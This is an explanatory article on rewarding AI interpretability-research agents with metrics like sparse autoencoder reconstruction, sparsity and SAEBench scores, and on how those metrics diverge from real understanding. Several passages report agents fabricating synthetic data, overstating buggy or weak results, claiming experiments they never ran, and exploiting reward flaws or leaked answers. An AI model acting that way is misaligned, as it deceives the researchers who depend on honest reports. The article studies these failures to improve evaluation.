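# Interpretability metrics as rewards for AI agents that do interpretability research

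## What does it mean to reward an AI agent for interpretability research?

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI systems. Developers design the procedure that trains a network, but they do not decide what it ends up computing. Training adjusts billions of numbers, and nobody documents what those numbers do. Most of this literature belongs to a branch called mechanistic interpretability, which examines a model's internal computations to explain its behaviour and, where possible, control it.

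AI agents now carry out some of this research. An interpretability agent plans and runs experiments on a neural network to explain it or to improve the tools for explaining it. Its designers score its results so that they can tell good ones from bad ones without reading them all. An outcome reward is a score for the final result, regardless of the steps that led to it. Outcome rewards suit programming and formal mathematics, where a test suite or a proof checker can determine whether an answer is right. Interpretability has no equivalent check. Its goal is understanding, which nobody can measure directly, so researchers use a proxy metric, which measures something related that they hope rises and falls with understanding.

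### One example and the vocabulary

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight language model from Anthropic, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued with "Austin". It could have worked this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it could have memorized the answer from a similar sentence in its training data, and the output alone does not show which.

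As a language model reads, it turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer of the network updates. The list can be treated as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number, and models seem to represent many properties of a text as directions in that space. A property that the model represents is called a feature. If Haiku has a feature for Texas, its activations reach further along one direction when Texas is relevant. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also requires a feature to be causally relevant, meaning that strengthening or weakening it should change how the model handles the concept.

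Models may well represent far more features than they have dimensions. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which features share dimensions and their directions overlap a little. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to squeeze five features into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature also registers at about 0.31 of its strength (the cosine of 72 degrees) along each neighbour. This interference does little harm when features are rare, because two seldom occur together. For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis, as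 Barez and colleagues point out. The usual evidence for it is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, which can have other causes.

The standard tool for pulling overlapping features apart is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small second network that takes an activation *h* and computes a long list of non-negative numbers *z*, nearly all of them zero. From these it rebuilds the activation:

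*ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ*

Each *d* is a direction the SAE has learned, and *b* is a constant. Each entry of *z* is a latent, one unit of the SAE's dictionary. Training favours rebuilding the activations accurately from few non-zero entries. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to a feature of the model, but the equation does not guarantee it. Lindsey and colleagues used a similar tool with 30 million latents, but theirs imitates part of the network's computation instead of rebuilding its activations. On the Dallas prompt, they found groups of latents that they could label "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin".

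A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. To test whether Haiku's activations carry the information that a city is in Texas, a researcher could collect activations from prompts about many cities and train a probe to distinguish the Texas cities from the rest. High accuracy would mean that the information is present, but the model might not use it.

Steering tests whether a model uses a representation. The experimenter changes the activations while the model runs, in the simplest case by adding a multiple of one direction (*h + αd*), and watches the output. In a more elaborate version, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas latents on the Dallas prompt and switched on California latents, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". Suppressing the Dallas latents made it name other state capitals, and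 suppressing the "say a capital" group made it produce words that were not capitals.

Together these results support a circuit, a subset of a model's components and their connections that is said to carry out a particular task. This circuit leads from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. The model also uses a shortcut alongside it, so the two-step account is correct but incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they captured only a small part of the mechanism.

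### Inventing a tool and investigating a model

An interpretability agent can work on the instruments or on the model, and these two jobs call for different scores.

An agent inventing a better tool might design a new SAE or a new way of training probes. One task in *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), a project on coding agents that do research, starts the agent from SAEBench, a public benchmark for SAEs. The agent has to find a better trade-off between accurate reconstruction and sparsity on held-out data. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Claude worked largely unattended and raised an SAE's F1 score, a standard measure of detection accuracy, from 0.88 to 0.97. This job produces software that anyone can rerun and score on fresh data.

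An agent that investigates a given model produces a claim about it, such as that a latent stands for Portuguese or that the model has a hidden goal (the subject of auditing games). *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents match latents to 20 concepts. For each concept, the agent gets a description and access to a dictionary of 131,072 latents for one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google. It writes its own test texts, including near misses such as an English text about Portuguese, sees which latents respond, and submits one latent. The evaluator compares that latent with an expert's choice on how prominently it responds to the concept, how well it separates the concept from near misses, and how far steering with it brings the concept into the model's output.

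The best agent scored 65.82 points overall, compared with 85.56 for the expert latents. The agents came close to the experts at separating the concept from near misses, where the best score was 92.91 against 98.92, but they were much further behind on steering, where it was 31.47 against 57.75. A latent that responds to Portuguese text may do little to make the model write Portuguese, and an agent scored only on separating the concept from near misses would have looked nearly expert.

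Most investigations lack even this much of an answer key. In *You and Your Research Agent*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes asking an agent to "find interesting SAE features" in Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences. The agent found a latent that responds to ribosomal RNA. Human researchers happened to have already published the same one, so the finding could be checked. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) observes that the findings of such agents are open-ended, vary considerably between runs, and often have no clear ground truth to compare them with.

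### Why the field looks suited to outcome rewards

In his talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan (2025) called the field a "dream problem" for research agents. Most experiments need only a model and some computing power. Researchers can test many claims causally by switching off a component and checking whether the model's behaviour changes, and toolkits for doing this already exist.

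Training SAEs is also cheap. Six SAEs with about 16,000 latents each, trained on a small open model, cost about a dollar of compute. People who work with SAE benchmarks suggested early on that improving SAEs would be a good first target for automated research because the loop is so short: the agent has an idea, changes the training code, trains an SAE, and gets a score.

By contrast, Goodfire's researchers write that software engineering has unit tests but research has "no such verifiable reward", and that their agents tend towards optimism. When a bug blocked the real results, the agents would generate synthetic data. They also described an F1 score of 0.5 as a meaningful signal and accepted a perfect accuracy that came from an error in the code. Chenhao Tan similarly reports that agents claimed to have run ablation studies (experiments that switch components off) that were not in their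 code. He thinks the bottleneck has moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them.

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) quantified this in *The Story is Not the Science*, the paper that grew out of the work in the talk. They built an agent that reruns the code behind interpretability research and applied it to 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by humans. Over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one failure of coherence, such as a conclusion that the results did not support. The standard was strict, since a single failed checklist item counted and many of the failures were missing packages or mismatched array shapes. The figures show that a finished write-up is poor evidence that the work behind it is sound. They do not show that agents are worse than people, because the sample includes projects by both.

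Tan and Goodfire can both be right because they describe different stages of the work. A computer can verify the experiment by confirming that swapping Texas for California produced "Sacramento". But people want to reward the interpretation, and repeating the swap cannot confirm that "Texas" is the best description of those latents, or that the Dallas prompt is typical of how the model handles geography.

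### Benchmark, selection rule, training reward

The same score can serve in three roles, and the pressure on it grows from one to the next.

A score used as a benchmark compares finished work. In SAEScientist-Bench, Tan and colleagues cut off the agents' internet access and withheld the evaluation texts and the experts' choices until each agent had submitted its latent. An agent under these conditions can guess what the evaluator will measure, but it cannot try thousands of answers against the final score.

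A search loop gives the agent many tries at raising its score. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the dataset and metric are frozen and the agent may edit one file, with instructions to keep only the changes that raise the metric. The loop can run for hundreds of decisions with nobody watching. *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) built such a loop around a score for interpretability itself. Its coding agent designs statistical models for tables of data. Another language model reads each one in printed form and answers questions about how the statistical model behaves, and better answers earn a higher score. The designers had to tell the coding agent not to memorise the test answers.

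Repeatedly keeping the highest-scoring candidate selects for errors in the score as well as for quality. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same spread, and the loop keeps the candidate with the highest score. On average, half of the winner's lead over a typical candidate is quality and half is luck. With 10 candidates, the winner scores about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. With 1,000 candidates, it scores about 3.2 above. Quality still improves, but the error in the winning score roughly doubles. This is a mild case because the candidates do not adapt to the errors.

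In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the agent's own weights after each round of attempts, making whatever earned a high score more likely. Training that rewards a flaw in the metric therefore teaches the agent a habit of exploiting it, which the agent may carry into investigations of other models, whereas a search loop that hits the same flaw produces one misleading result.

### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

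Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the term reward hacking for the case where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance by the true standard. They call a proxy hackable if there are two ways of acting, *π* and *π′*, such that the proxy favours one and the true reward favours the other:

*J*ₚᵣₒₓᵧ(*π*) < *J*ₚᵣₒₓᵧ(*π′*) while *J*ₜᵣᵤₑ(*π*) > *J*ₜᵣᵤₑ(*π′*)

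where *J* is the average reward that a way of acting brings in. Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy gives points for the attic and the bedroom only, it is incomplete but safe: whenever the proxy score goes up, the true score stays level or goes up too. If the proxy gives points for the attic alone, then cleaning the attic (proxy 1, true value 1) beats cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true value 2), and the owner loses by it.

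Skalse and colleagues also prove that if the agent may follow any policy, including randomised ones, every proxy is hackable unless it or the true reward is constant. Every interpretability metric of any interest is therefore hackable in principle. The theorem shows only that some change of policy would raise the proxy and lower the true reward, not whether an actual search would find that change. The worry is that optimisation will first raise both the proxy and the true reward, and that the true reward will then collapse while the proxy keeps rising, so that a plot of the proxy alone would show steady progress.

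*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes between agents exploiting flaws in the reward signal and agents exploiting gaps in the environment, though it notes that the boundary is fuzzy. An agent that improves an SAE's reconstruction with latents that match nothing in the model would be exploiting the signal. An agent that found the experts' answers in a file on the same machine would be exploiting the environment. A better metric helps against the first exploit but not the second, which calls for better isolation.

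This general observation is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give its common wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". They distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure too far stops helping the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. Which form applies depends on the size and frequency of the gaps between the measure and the goal. If the gap is occasionally enormous, selecting strongly for high scores picks out those cases, and the goal can suffer.

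*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law. The regressional mechanism is the effect of luck described above. In the extremal one, optimisation leads to unusual cases where the old correlation no longer holds. The causal one arises when the measure and the goal share a common cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which correlates with quality because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better. Scores from a judge of neuron descriptions could have the same problem. The adversarial mechanism requires an agent that manipulates the measure on purpose, and the 2022 paper set it aside because its models were too weak to do that. This is harder to justify now that agents have invented data to finish a figure.

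### A working standard and four tests

To say that a metric no longer tracks understanding, we need some idea of what understanding is. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), someone who understands a network can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour on arbitrary inputs or to achieve practical goals. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly compares the interpretability researcher to a physicist who wants to predict the weather and perhaps steer it, and says the researcher's understanding should generalise. The working standard is that someone understands a model to the extent that they can predict its behaviour on new inputs and the effects of interventions on it.

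By this standard, a person who has only seen Haiku answer "Austin" understands very little, while a person who knows about the Texas step understands more because they can predict what the California swap will do. The standard also allows for degrees of understanding, which Barez and colleagues propose measuring as the share of predictions people get right with an explanation minus the share they get right without it. They subtract the second share because people can often guess what a model will do without an explanation.

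*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda by Barez, the survey's lead author, proposes a rival standard, that an explanation is good if it lets an expert notice that the model is wrong. For example, a doctor who learns that a diagnosis relied on the typical iron levels of an age group can object that this patient is not typical. Barez warns that a system optimised for prediction accuracy might produce explanations that sound correct but catch no errors. The warning is fair, but the two standards are closer than they look, because the doctor has in effect predicted where the model will fail. A reader can do well on average by expecting a model to be right, so the predictions that matter most are about cases where it does something unexpected.

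Four tests of any metric follow from the working standard.

1. Does a randomised control score low? An explanation with random content helps nobody predict anything, so a metric that gives it a high mark is measuring something else. SAEScientist-Bench has this test built into its steering score, which counts only the effect beyond that of a random direction of the same length, or of no steering at all if that baseline is higher.

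2. Does the metric track known ground truth? In toy networks, and in models with planted behaviours, researchers know the right answer and can check whether better explanations get better scores. An expert's opinion is a weaker substitute. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* found that apparent agreement with human explanations hid deeper problems.

3. Does it keep tracking quality when an agent optimises it hard? A correlation across ordinary research says little about the extreme cases that a search will turn up. Barez and colleagues expect trouble here: if automated interpretability improves models that then do the interpreting, they warn, the loop may saturate the metrics with no real gain in understanding. Running this test takes a second measurement that the agent has not optimised.

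4. Do gains transfer to other models and tasks? The standard asks for predictions about new cases, and an improvement that exists only on the original benchmark supplies none. *The Agentic Scientist* requires SAE improvements to hold across two families of language models. Bai and colleagues have an agent read a finished project and then test its findings on a new model or new data.

The tests differ greatly in how much work they require. A random control takes little more than another run of the same code, while the optimisation test requires someone to have a capable agent maximise the metric and then check independently what, if anything, improved along with the score. A benchmark that compares finished work can be used for a while without that result, but a training reward cannot, because training itself optimises against the metric, whether or not anyone measures the outcome.

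## Do better reconstruction and sparsity mean better features?

The easiest score to obtain for an agent that improves SAEs is the SAE training loss, which needs no labelled data, human reader or language model judge. Using it as a reward assumes that a dictionary that reconstructs activations accurately from few latents is a dictionary of the model's features. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, call that link conjectural, and researchers have since proved that it fails in several simple cases.

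### The loss and the frontier

The sum *ĥ*, which rebuilds an activation *h* from latents *z* and directions *d*, is the output of the SAE's decoder. The encoder computes the latents, using the decoder's constant *b*:

*z = σ(E(h − b) + e)*

Each row of the matrix *E* holds the direction that one latent responds to, *e* shifts the point at which it starts to respond, and *σ* replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts all of these, together with the directions *d*, to minimise the average of

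*L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)*

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' strengths, weighted by *λ*. Researchers would rather penalise L0, the number of active latents, but L0 changes in jumps, so it gives no useful gradient for training. L1 is therefore a proxy for L0, which is itself a proxy for interpretability. Halving every *z* and doubling every *d* would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Designers close this loophole by fixing the length of each *d* at 1.

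Some newer designs drop the L1 penalty and limit L0 more directly. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* strongest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. A BatchTopK SAE applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent and uses its own sparsity penalty.

Papers usually report reconstruction as explained variance:

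*explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)*

where *h̄* is the mean activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than guessing the mean every time. An alternative, loss recovered, feeds *ĥ* back into the language model in place of *h* and measures how much the model's predictions suffer.

More active latents allow a better reconstruction, so an SAE has to be judged on both reconstruction and sparsity. Researchers train a series of SAEs at different sparsity levels and plot reconstruction against L0. The best achievable combinations form a frontier, and a new design counts as an improvement if its curve lies above the old one. *The Agentic Scientist* sets its coding agents this kind of target.

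### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty distorts even the simplest case. Suppose that a feature is present with strength *x* and that one latent, with activation *a*, has exactly the right direction. The loss is

*(a − x)² + λa*

The slope of the loss, *2(a − x) + λ*, is zero at *a = x − λ/2*. With *x* = 1 and *λ* = 0.2, the best activation is 0.9, where the loss is 0.19, compared with 0.20 at the correct value of 1. This effect, called shrinkage, makes every active latent too low by the same amount and removes any feature weaker than 0.1.

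In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues removed shrinkage by splitting the encoder into two parts. One determines whether a latent is active, and the other estimates how strongly. The L1 penalty applies only to the first. On language models of up to 7 billion parameters, these Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as the older design for comparable reconstruction.

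That is a large improvement on the frontier. The team also had raters score 342 latents from both designs as interpretable (2 points), maybe interpretable (1) or not (0), mostly without knowing which design a latent came from. Gated SAEs scored 0.13 points higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26, and a significance test did not rule out that the two designs were equally interpretable. The study was small, so a modest gain may be real. Still, halving L0 raised the ratings much less than one would expect from the frontier.

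### Absorption and splitting

Shrinkage affects how strongly a latent responds. Absorption affects what it responds to, and it can occur with no reconstruction error at all.

Suppose a parent feature P, such as "starts with S", and a child feature C, such as "is the word *short*", which occurs only when P does, have directions that are orthogonal unit vectors. A researcher would want one latent for each feature. When both features are present, both of these latents are active at strength 1, so L0 and L1 are both 2.

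Another dictionary keeps the latent for P but replaces the latent for C with one for "P and C together". The new latent's direction is (P + C)/√2, so a single activation of √2, or about 1.41, reconstructs the sum. The encoder row for the P latent changes to P − C, which gives 1 when P occurs alone and 0 when C is also present. Reconstruction is perfect in every case, and when both occur, L0 drops from 2 to 1 and L1 from 2 to 1.41.

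If C accompanies 30% of P's occurrences, the average L1 cost per occurrence of P falls from 1.30 to 1.12. The second dictionary therefore has the lower loss for any positive *λ*. But its latent for P stays at zero whenever C is present, so that latent detects only 70% of P's occurrences (its recall). Its precision is still perfect, so a person looking through the texts that activate it would see only words that start with S.

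*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) is the source of this example and also proves a general version, in which reconstruction stays perfect and the sparsity penalty keeps falling as absorption increases. The team then found absorption in Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google. One latent in a public SAE for this model is active on most tokens that begin with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but not on "short". A latent for variants of the word "short" is active there instead. Switching off that second latent sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. Doing so had little effect when the team first removed the "starts with S" direction from the latent, which shows that it had been carrying the spelling information.

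Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser ones. They studied only the task of identifying a word's first letter, where answers are easy to check, and their measure counts only clear-cut cases, so it probably underestimates the rate of absorption. If something similar happens to a latent for deception, the latent could miss whole categories of deceptive text while looking reliable on the examples a researcher inspects.

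Absorption is related to feature splitting but more harmful. In feature splitting, several specific latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent from a smaller one. For example, a latent for mathematics might split into latents for algebra and geometry. In another SAE for Gemma-2-2B, one latent responds to words that begin with a lowercase l and another to words that begin with a capital L. This need not be a problem, because the two latents together cover the letter and a researcher can find both. But it means that no single level of detail is correct, and Makelov and colleagues saw SAEs divide what seemed to be one concept among many latents.

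### Hedging

Narrower dictionaries suffer less from absorption, but the reconstruction term pushes their latents to mix features. Suppose that P occurs alone on 30% of inputs, P and C occur together on 10%, neither occurs on the rest, and the SAE has only one latent. Ideally the latent would represent P and ignore C. If the same direction serves as encoder and decoder, a latent that points along P has an average squared error of 0.10, because it misses C on a tenth of the inputs. Tilting it about 17 degrees towards C lowers the error to 0.07, because the tilt adds a little error when P occurs alone but removes more when C is present. Training therefore produces a latent that is mostly P with some C mixed in.

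*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) named this fault and analysed this case. A correlation between two features can be enough to cause hedging, even without a strict hierarchy. If the correlation is negative, the latent includes a negative component of the missing feature, and a stronger sparsity penalty does not remove it.

To look for hedging in Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths, added 64 new latents to each, and continued training. If the old latents contained pieces of features that had no latent of their own, they should lose those pieces as the new latents learned the features. The old latents shifted more along the new latents' directions than along random ones. The effect was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536. All real SAEs probably have some hedging, since even very wide ones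 seem to have fewer latents than the model has features.

Matryoshka SAEs address absorption by training nested dictionaries. The first few latents have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then a larger group that includes them has to do the same, and so on. The loss adds up the errors of all the groups. The smallest group may have no latent for "short", so its latent for "starts with S" has to stay active on that word. However, the inner groups are narrow dictionaries, and Chanin and colleagues found that they hedge more. Adjusting how much each group counts in the loss gives a better balance between absorption and hedging, but both remain.

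### The wrong L0

An SAE with enough latents for every feature can still learn the wrong features if too few latents may be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial activations from 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. One trained with an L0 of 5 learned latents that each mixed several features, yet its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. The correct dictionary would therefore look worse on a frontier plot.

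With 5 latents to cover 11 features, reconstruction error falls when each latent also includes parts of the features that usually occur with its own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the correct dictionary is then not even a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it even if it starts there. In a smaller experiment with five features, two of them active on average, an L0 of 1.8 instead of 2 was enough to cause this mixing. Latents also pick up negative components of features that rarely occur with their own, so a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature. They suspect that these mixtures explain some of the disappointing results of steering with SAE latents, since the negative of a feature may not correspond to any concept.

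An L0 that is too high also mixes features, though many of the latents remain correct. But on the frontier, a lower L0 always counts as better. If each model has a correct L0, an agent that lowers L0 while holding reconstruction steady may be making its SAE worse.

In a real model, nobody knows the correct L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, because latents that share pieces of the same features should point in more similar directions. In their toy models, this average is lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rises sharply below an L0 of about 200, and classifiers that use a few latents also perform best near that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

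The estimate is rough and is recommended mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. Results on first-letter detection in Gemma-2-2B suggest a different L0, since Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest latents for that task at an L0 between about 25 and 100. The similarity measure would also make a poor reward, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost orthogonal, so a dictionary that had learned nothing would score well. More promisingly, JumpReLU SAEs trained with a recipe from Anthropic settled near the toy model's true L0 over a wide range of penalty weights.

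### Tests with known features

These faults all have simple causes that researchers can study one at a time. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs would find the right features when most of those causes were absent. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each artificial activation from about 20 of them. The features were independent, which excludes hierarchy and correlation. Each SAE had the correct number of latents (3,200) and the correct L0 (20).

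When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 features, counting a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its stricter sparsity limit, which allows fewer other solutions.

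They then made some features far more common than others, as in real language models. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7 to 9%. The features that the SAEs found were almost all among the most common ones. The loss encourages this because, under the distribution in this test, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature occurrences. Makelov and colleagues saw a similar bias towards features with large magnitudes. A safety researcher may care most about rare features, even though they contribute little to the average error.

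Severe interference between features makes the test harsh. With 3,200 random directions in only 100 dimensions, a typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.36 with its nearest neighbour. TopK's advantage may also be specific to the artificial data. On a real model, TopK SAEs, like the other architectures, did little better than versions with frozen random parts.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger and more realistic test. Its artificial model has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and the typical similarity between nearest neighbours is about 0.15. Two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies in which a child can occur only with its parent and siblings can't occur together, just as a single animal can't be both a dog and a bird. Features are weakly correlated throughout the model, a few are much more common than the rest, and about 34 are active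 at a time. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than there are features to capture.

Since the true features are known, the benchmark can score an SAE against them in two ways:

- The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, compares directions. An algorithm pairs each latent with a different true feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and the score is the average absolute cosine similarity of the pairs.
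- The F1 score treats each latent as a detector for the feature whose direction it matches best. It combines the detector's precision and recall, and the benchmark reports the average over all latents.

F1 allows several latents to have the same best match, so an SAE full of copies of one easy feature could get a high score. MCC would penalize the copies because it matches each feature to only one latent. But MCC compares only decoder directions, so it would not penalize a latent that has the right direction but is active at the wrong times, as happens to the parent latent in absorption.

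The best SAEs in the paper reached an F1 score of about 0.88. Supervised probes trained on the same activations, with labels for each feature, reached 0.974. A simple classifier could therefore read the information from the activations, but the SAEs failed to isolate it. Claude's largely unattended work on SAEs also used this benchmark.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the clearest conflict between reconstruction and feature quality in Matching Pursuit SAEs. An ordinary SAE computes all its latents in one step, while a Matching Pursuit SAE picks the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on what remains. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the highest explained variance of all the designs but poor MCC and F1 scores.

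To find out why, the researchers varied the number of dimensions from 1,536 down to 256, which forces the features to overlap more. Explained variance fell for the other SAEs, as expected on a harder problem, but rose for the Matching Pursuit SAEs, even as their MCC and F1 scores dropped. The step-by-step encoder is flexible enough to improve reconstruction by fitting accidental overlaps between features, and fewer dimensions create more of these overlaps. An agent searching for better encoders with only the reconstruction score as a guide would have kept this design.

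Matryoshka SAEs showed the opposite pattern, with the best MCC and F1 scores and poor reconstruction. A reward based on the frontier would have rejected them. Yet when Korznikov and colleagues trained their own four architectures on the same benchmark, reconstruction ranked them correctly. With 20 active latents, the results were as follows, where the last column gives the average similarity between a true feature and the closest latent:

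| Architecture | Explained variance | Similarity to true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

Here the Matryoshka SAE came last on both measures. The two teams used different training settings and somewhat different measures of similarity, and either could explain the disagreement. Better reconstruction can therefore accompany better or worse features, and on a real model we can't measure the values in the last column to find out which.

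Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound. Each of its features is a single direction by construction, which is the case SAEs were designed for, so an architecture that fails here is unlikely to work on a real model. Success is weaker evidence about real models, because some of their features may not be single directions, and nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they correlate.

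### Different seeds, different latents

One test works on real models even though their true features are unknown. If training finds the true features, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights should learn the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this test on several language models. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by the similarity of their encoder directions and once by the similarity of their decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both methods gave the same pair and both similarities were at least 0.7.

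SAEs with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features. SAEs for the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%, and even across nine SAEs, about 35% of latents appeared in only one. Many of the unshared latents were hard to interpret, but some had clear meanings. One, which responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had no counterpart in the other SAE.

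The result shows that one training run does not yield a complete list of the model's features. The unshared latents may still be meaningful, because if a model has many more features than the SAE has latents, each run could find a different selection of real features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to break down activations, but not the only one.

Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the features are correct either. SAEs trained with the L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller SAEs had found more than 90% of latents in common between runs. But the L1 penalty favors absorption in every run, so the same error can appear each time. An agent rewarded for consistency could also raise it by making the dictionary smaller, since Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs with fewer latents.

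### Reconstruction as a minimum requirement

SAEs can still be useful. Makelov and colleagues tested them on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the small language model GPT-2 completes with "Mary". Earlier research had worked out which parts of the model do this and what information they use. The team used labels to build a reference dictionary. Its direction for "Mary", for example, is the average activation on sentences where Mary is the right answer, minus the average over all sentences. Some Gated and TopK SAEs, trained without labels on sentences of this kind, were about as effective as the reference dictionary for changing the names in the model's activations. The task is narrow, but the test measures control over the model rather than how accurately an SAE reconstructs its activations.

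Reconstruction may still be worth requiring, because latents cannot explain the part of an activation that they fail to reconstruct, and the behaviour of interest may depend on that part. Korznikov and colleagues accept that good results on standard metrics may be necessary, though not sufficient, for an SAE to have learned meaningful features.

Even if reconstruction is used only as a minimum requirement, the threshold should be lenient. At an L0 of 5, the correct dictionary in *Sparse but Wrong* had almost twice the error of the wrong one, so a threshold based on the best available score would have excluded it. A lenient threshold would still reject SAEs that leave out most of the activation, provided the L0 is not too small. Above that threshold, an agent can improve its score by absorbing, hedging or fitting noise as well as by finding features, and the score doesn't show which it did.

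## Do broader sparse autoencoder benchmarks measure what they claim to?

Since reconstruction is a weak guide, researchers have tested SAEs on what people want to do with them, such as finding a concept or changing one fact without disturbing others. In *SAEBench* (2025), Karvonen, Rager and colleagues combined eight measurements into one suite, which has become the standard way to compare SAEs. Scoring an SAE takes one or two hours, so an agent could run the suite many times.

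### What SAEBench measures

- Loss recovered is 1 if the SAE's reconstruction does no harm to the language model's predictions, and 0 if it does as much harm as replacing the activations with zeros.
- For automated interpretability, a language model describes a latent from texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict which other texts will.
- Sparse probing picks the one, two or five latents that differ most between texts with and without a concept, such as texts in French, and trains a probe on those latents alone.
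- Absorption measures how much of the information about a word's first letter sits in latents other than the main ones for that letter.
- RAVEL swaps latent values between entities, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan. The score is the average of "cause" (how often the target attribute changes) and "isolation" (how often other attributes, such as the language spoken in Paris, stay the same).
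- The unlearning test forces latents for biology texts to negative values. The model should then fail questions about dangerous biology but still answer questions on other subjects.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe for profession, trained on data where profession and gender always coincide. Switching off the latents most associated with gender should make the probe better at identifying professions.
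- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate probe for each of several classes. Switching off the latents for one class should damage that class's probe and spare the others.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs with seven architectures on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. SAEs with better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably score better on the other metrics. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but they had the best scores on five of the eight metrics at the usual sparsity levels. Increasing dictionary size from about 4,000 latents to 65,000 generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability but worsened absorption and, for most architectures, SCR.

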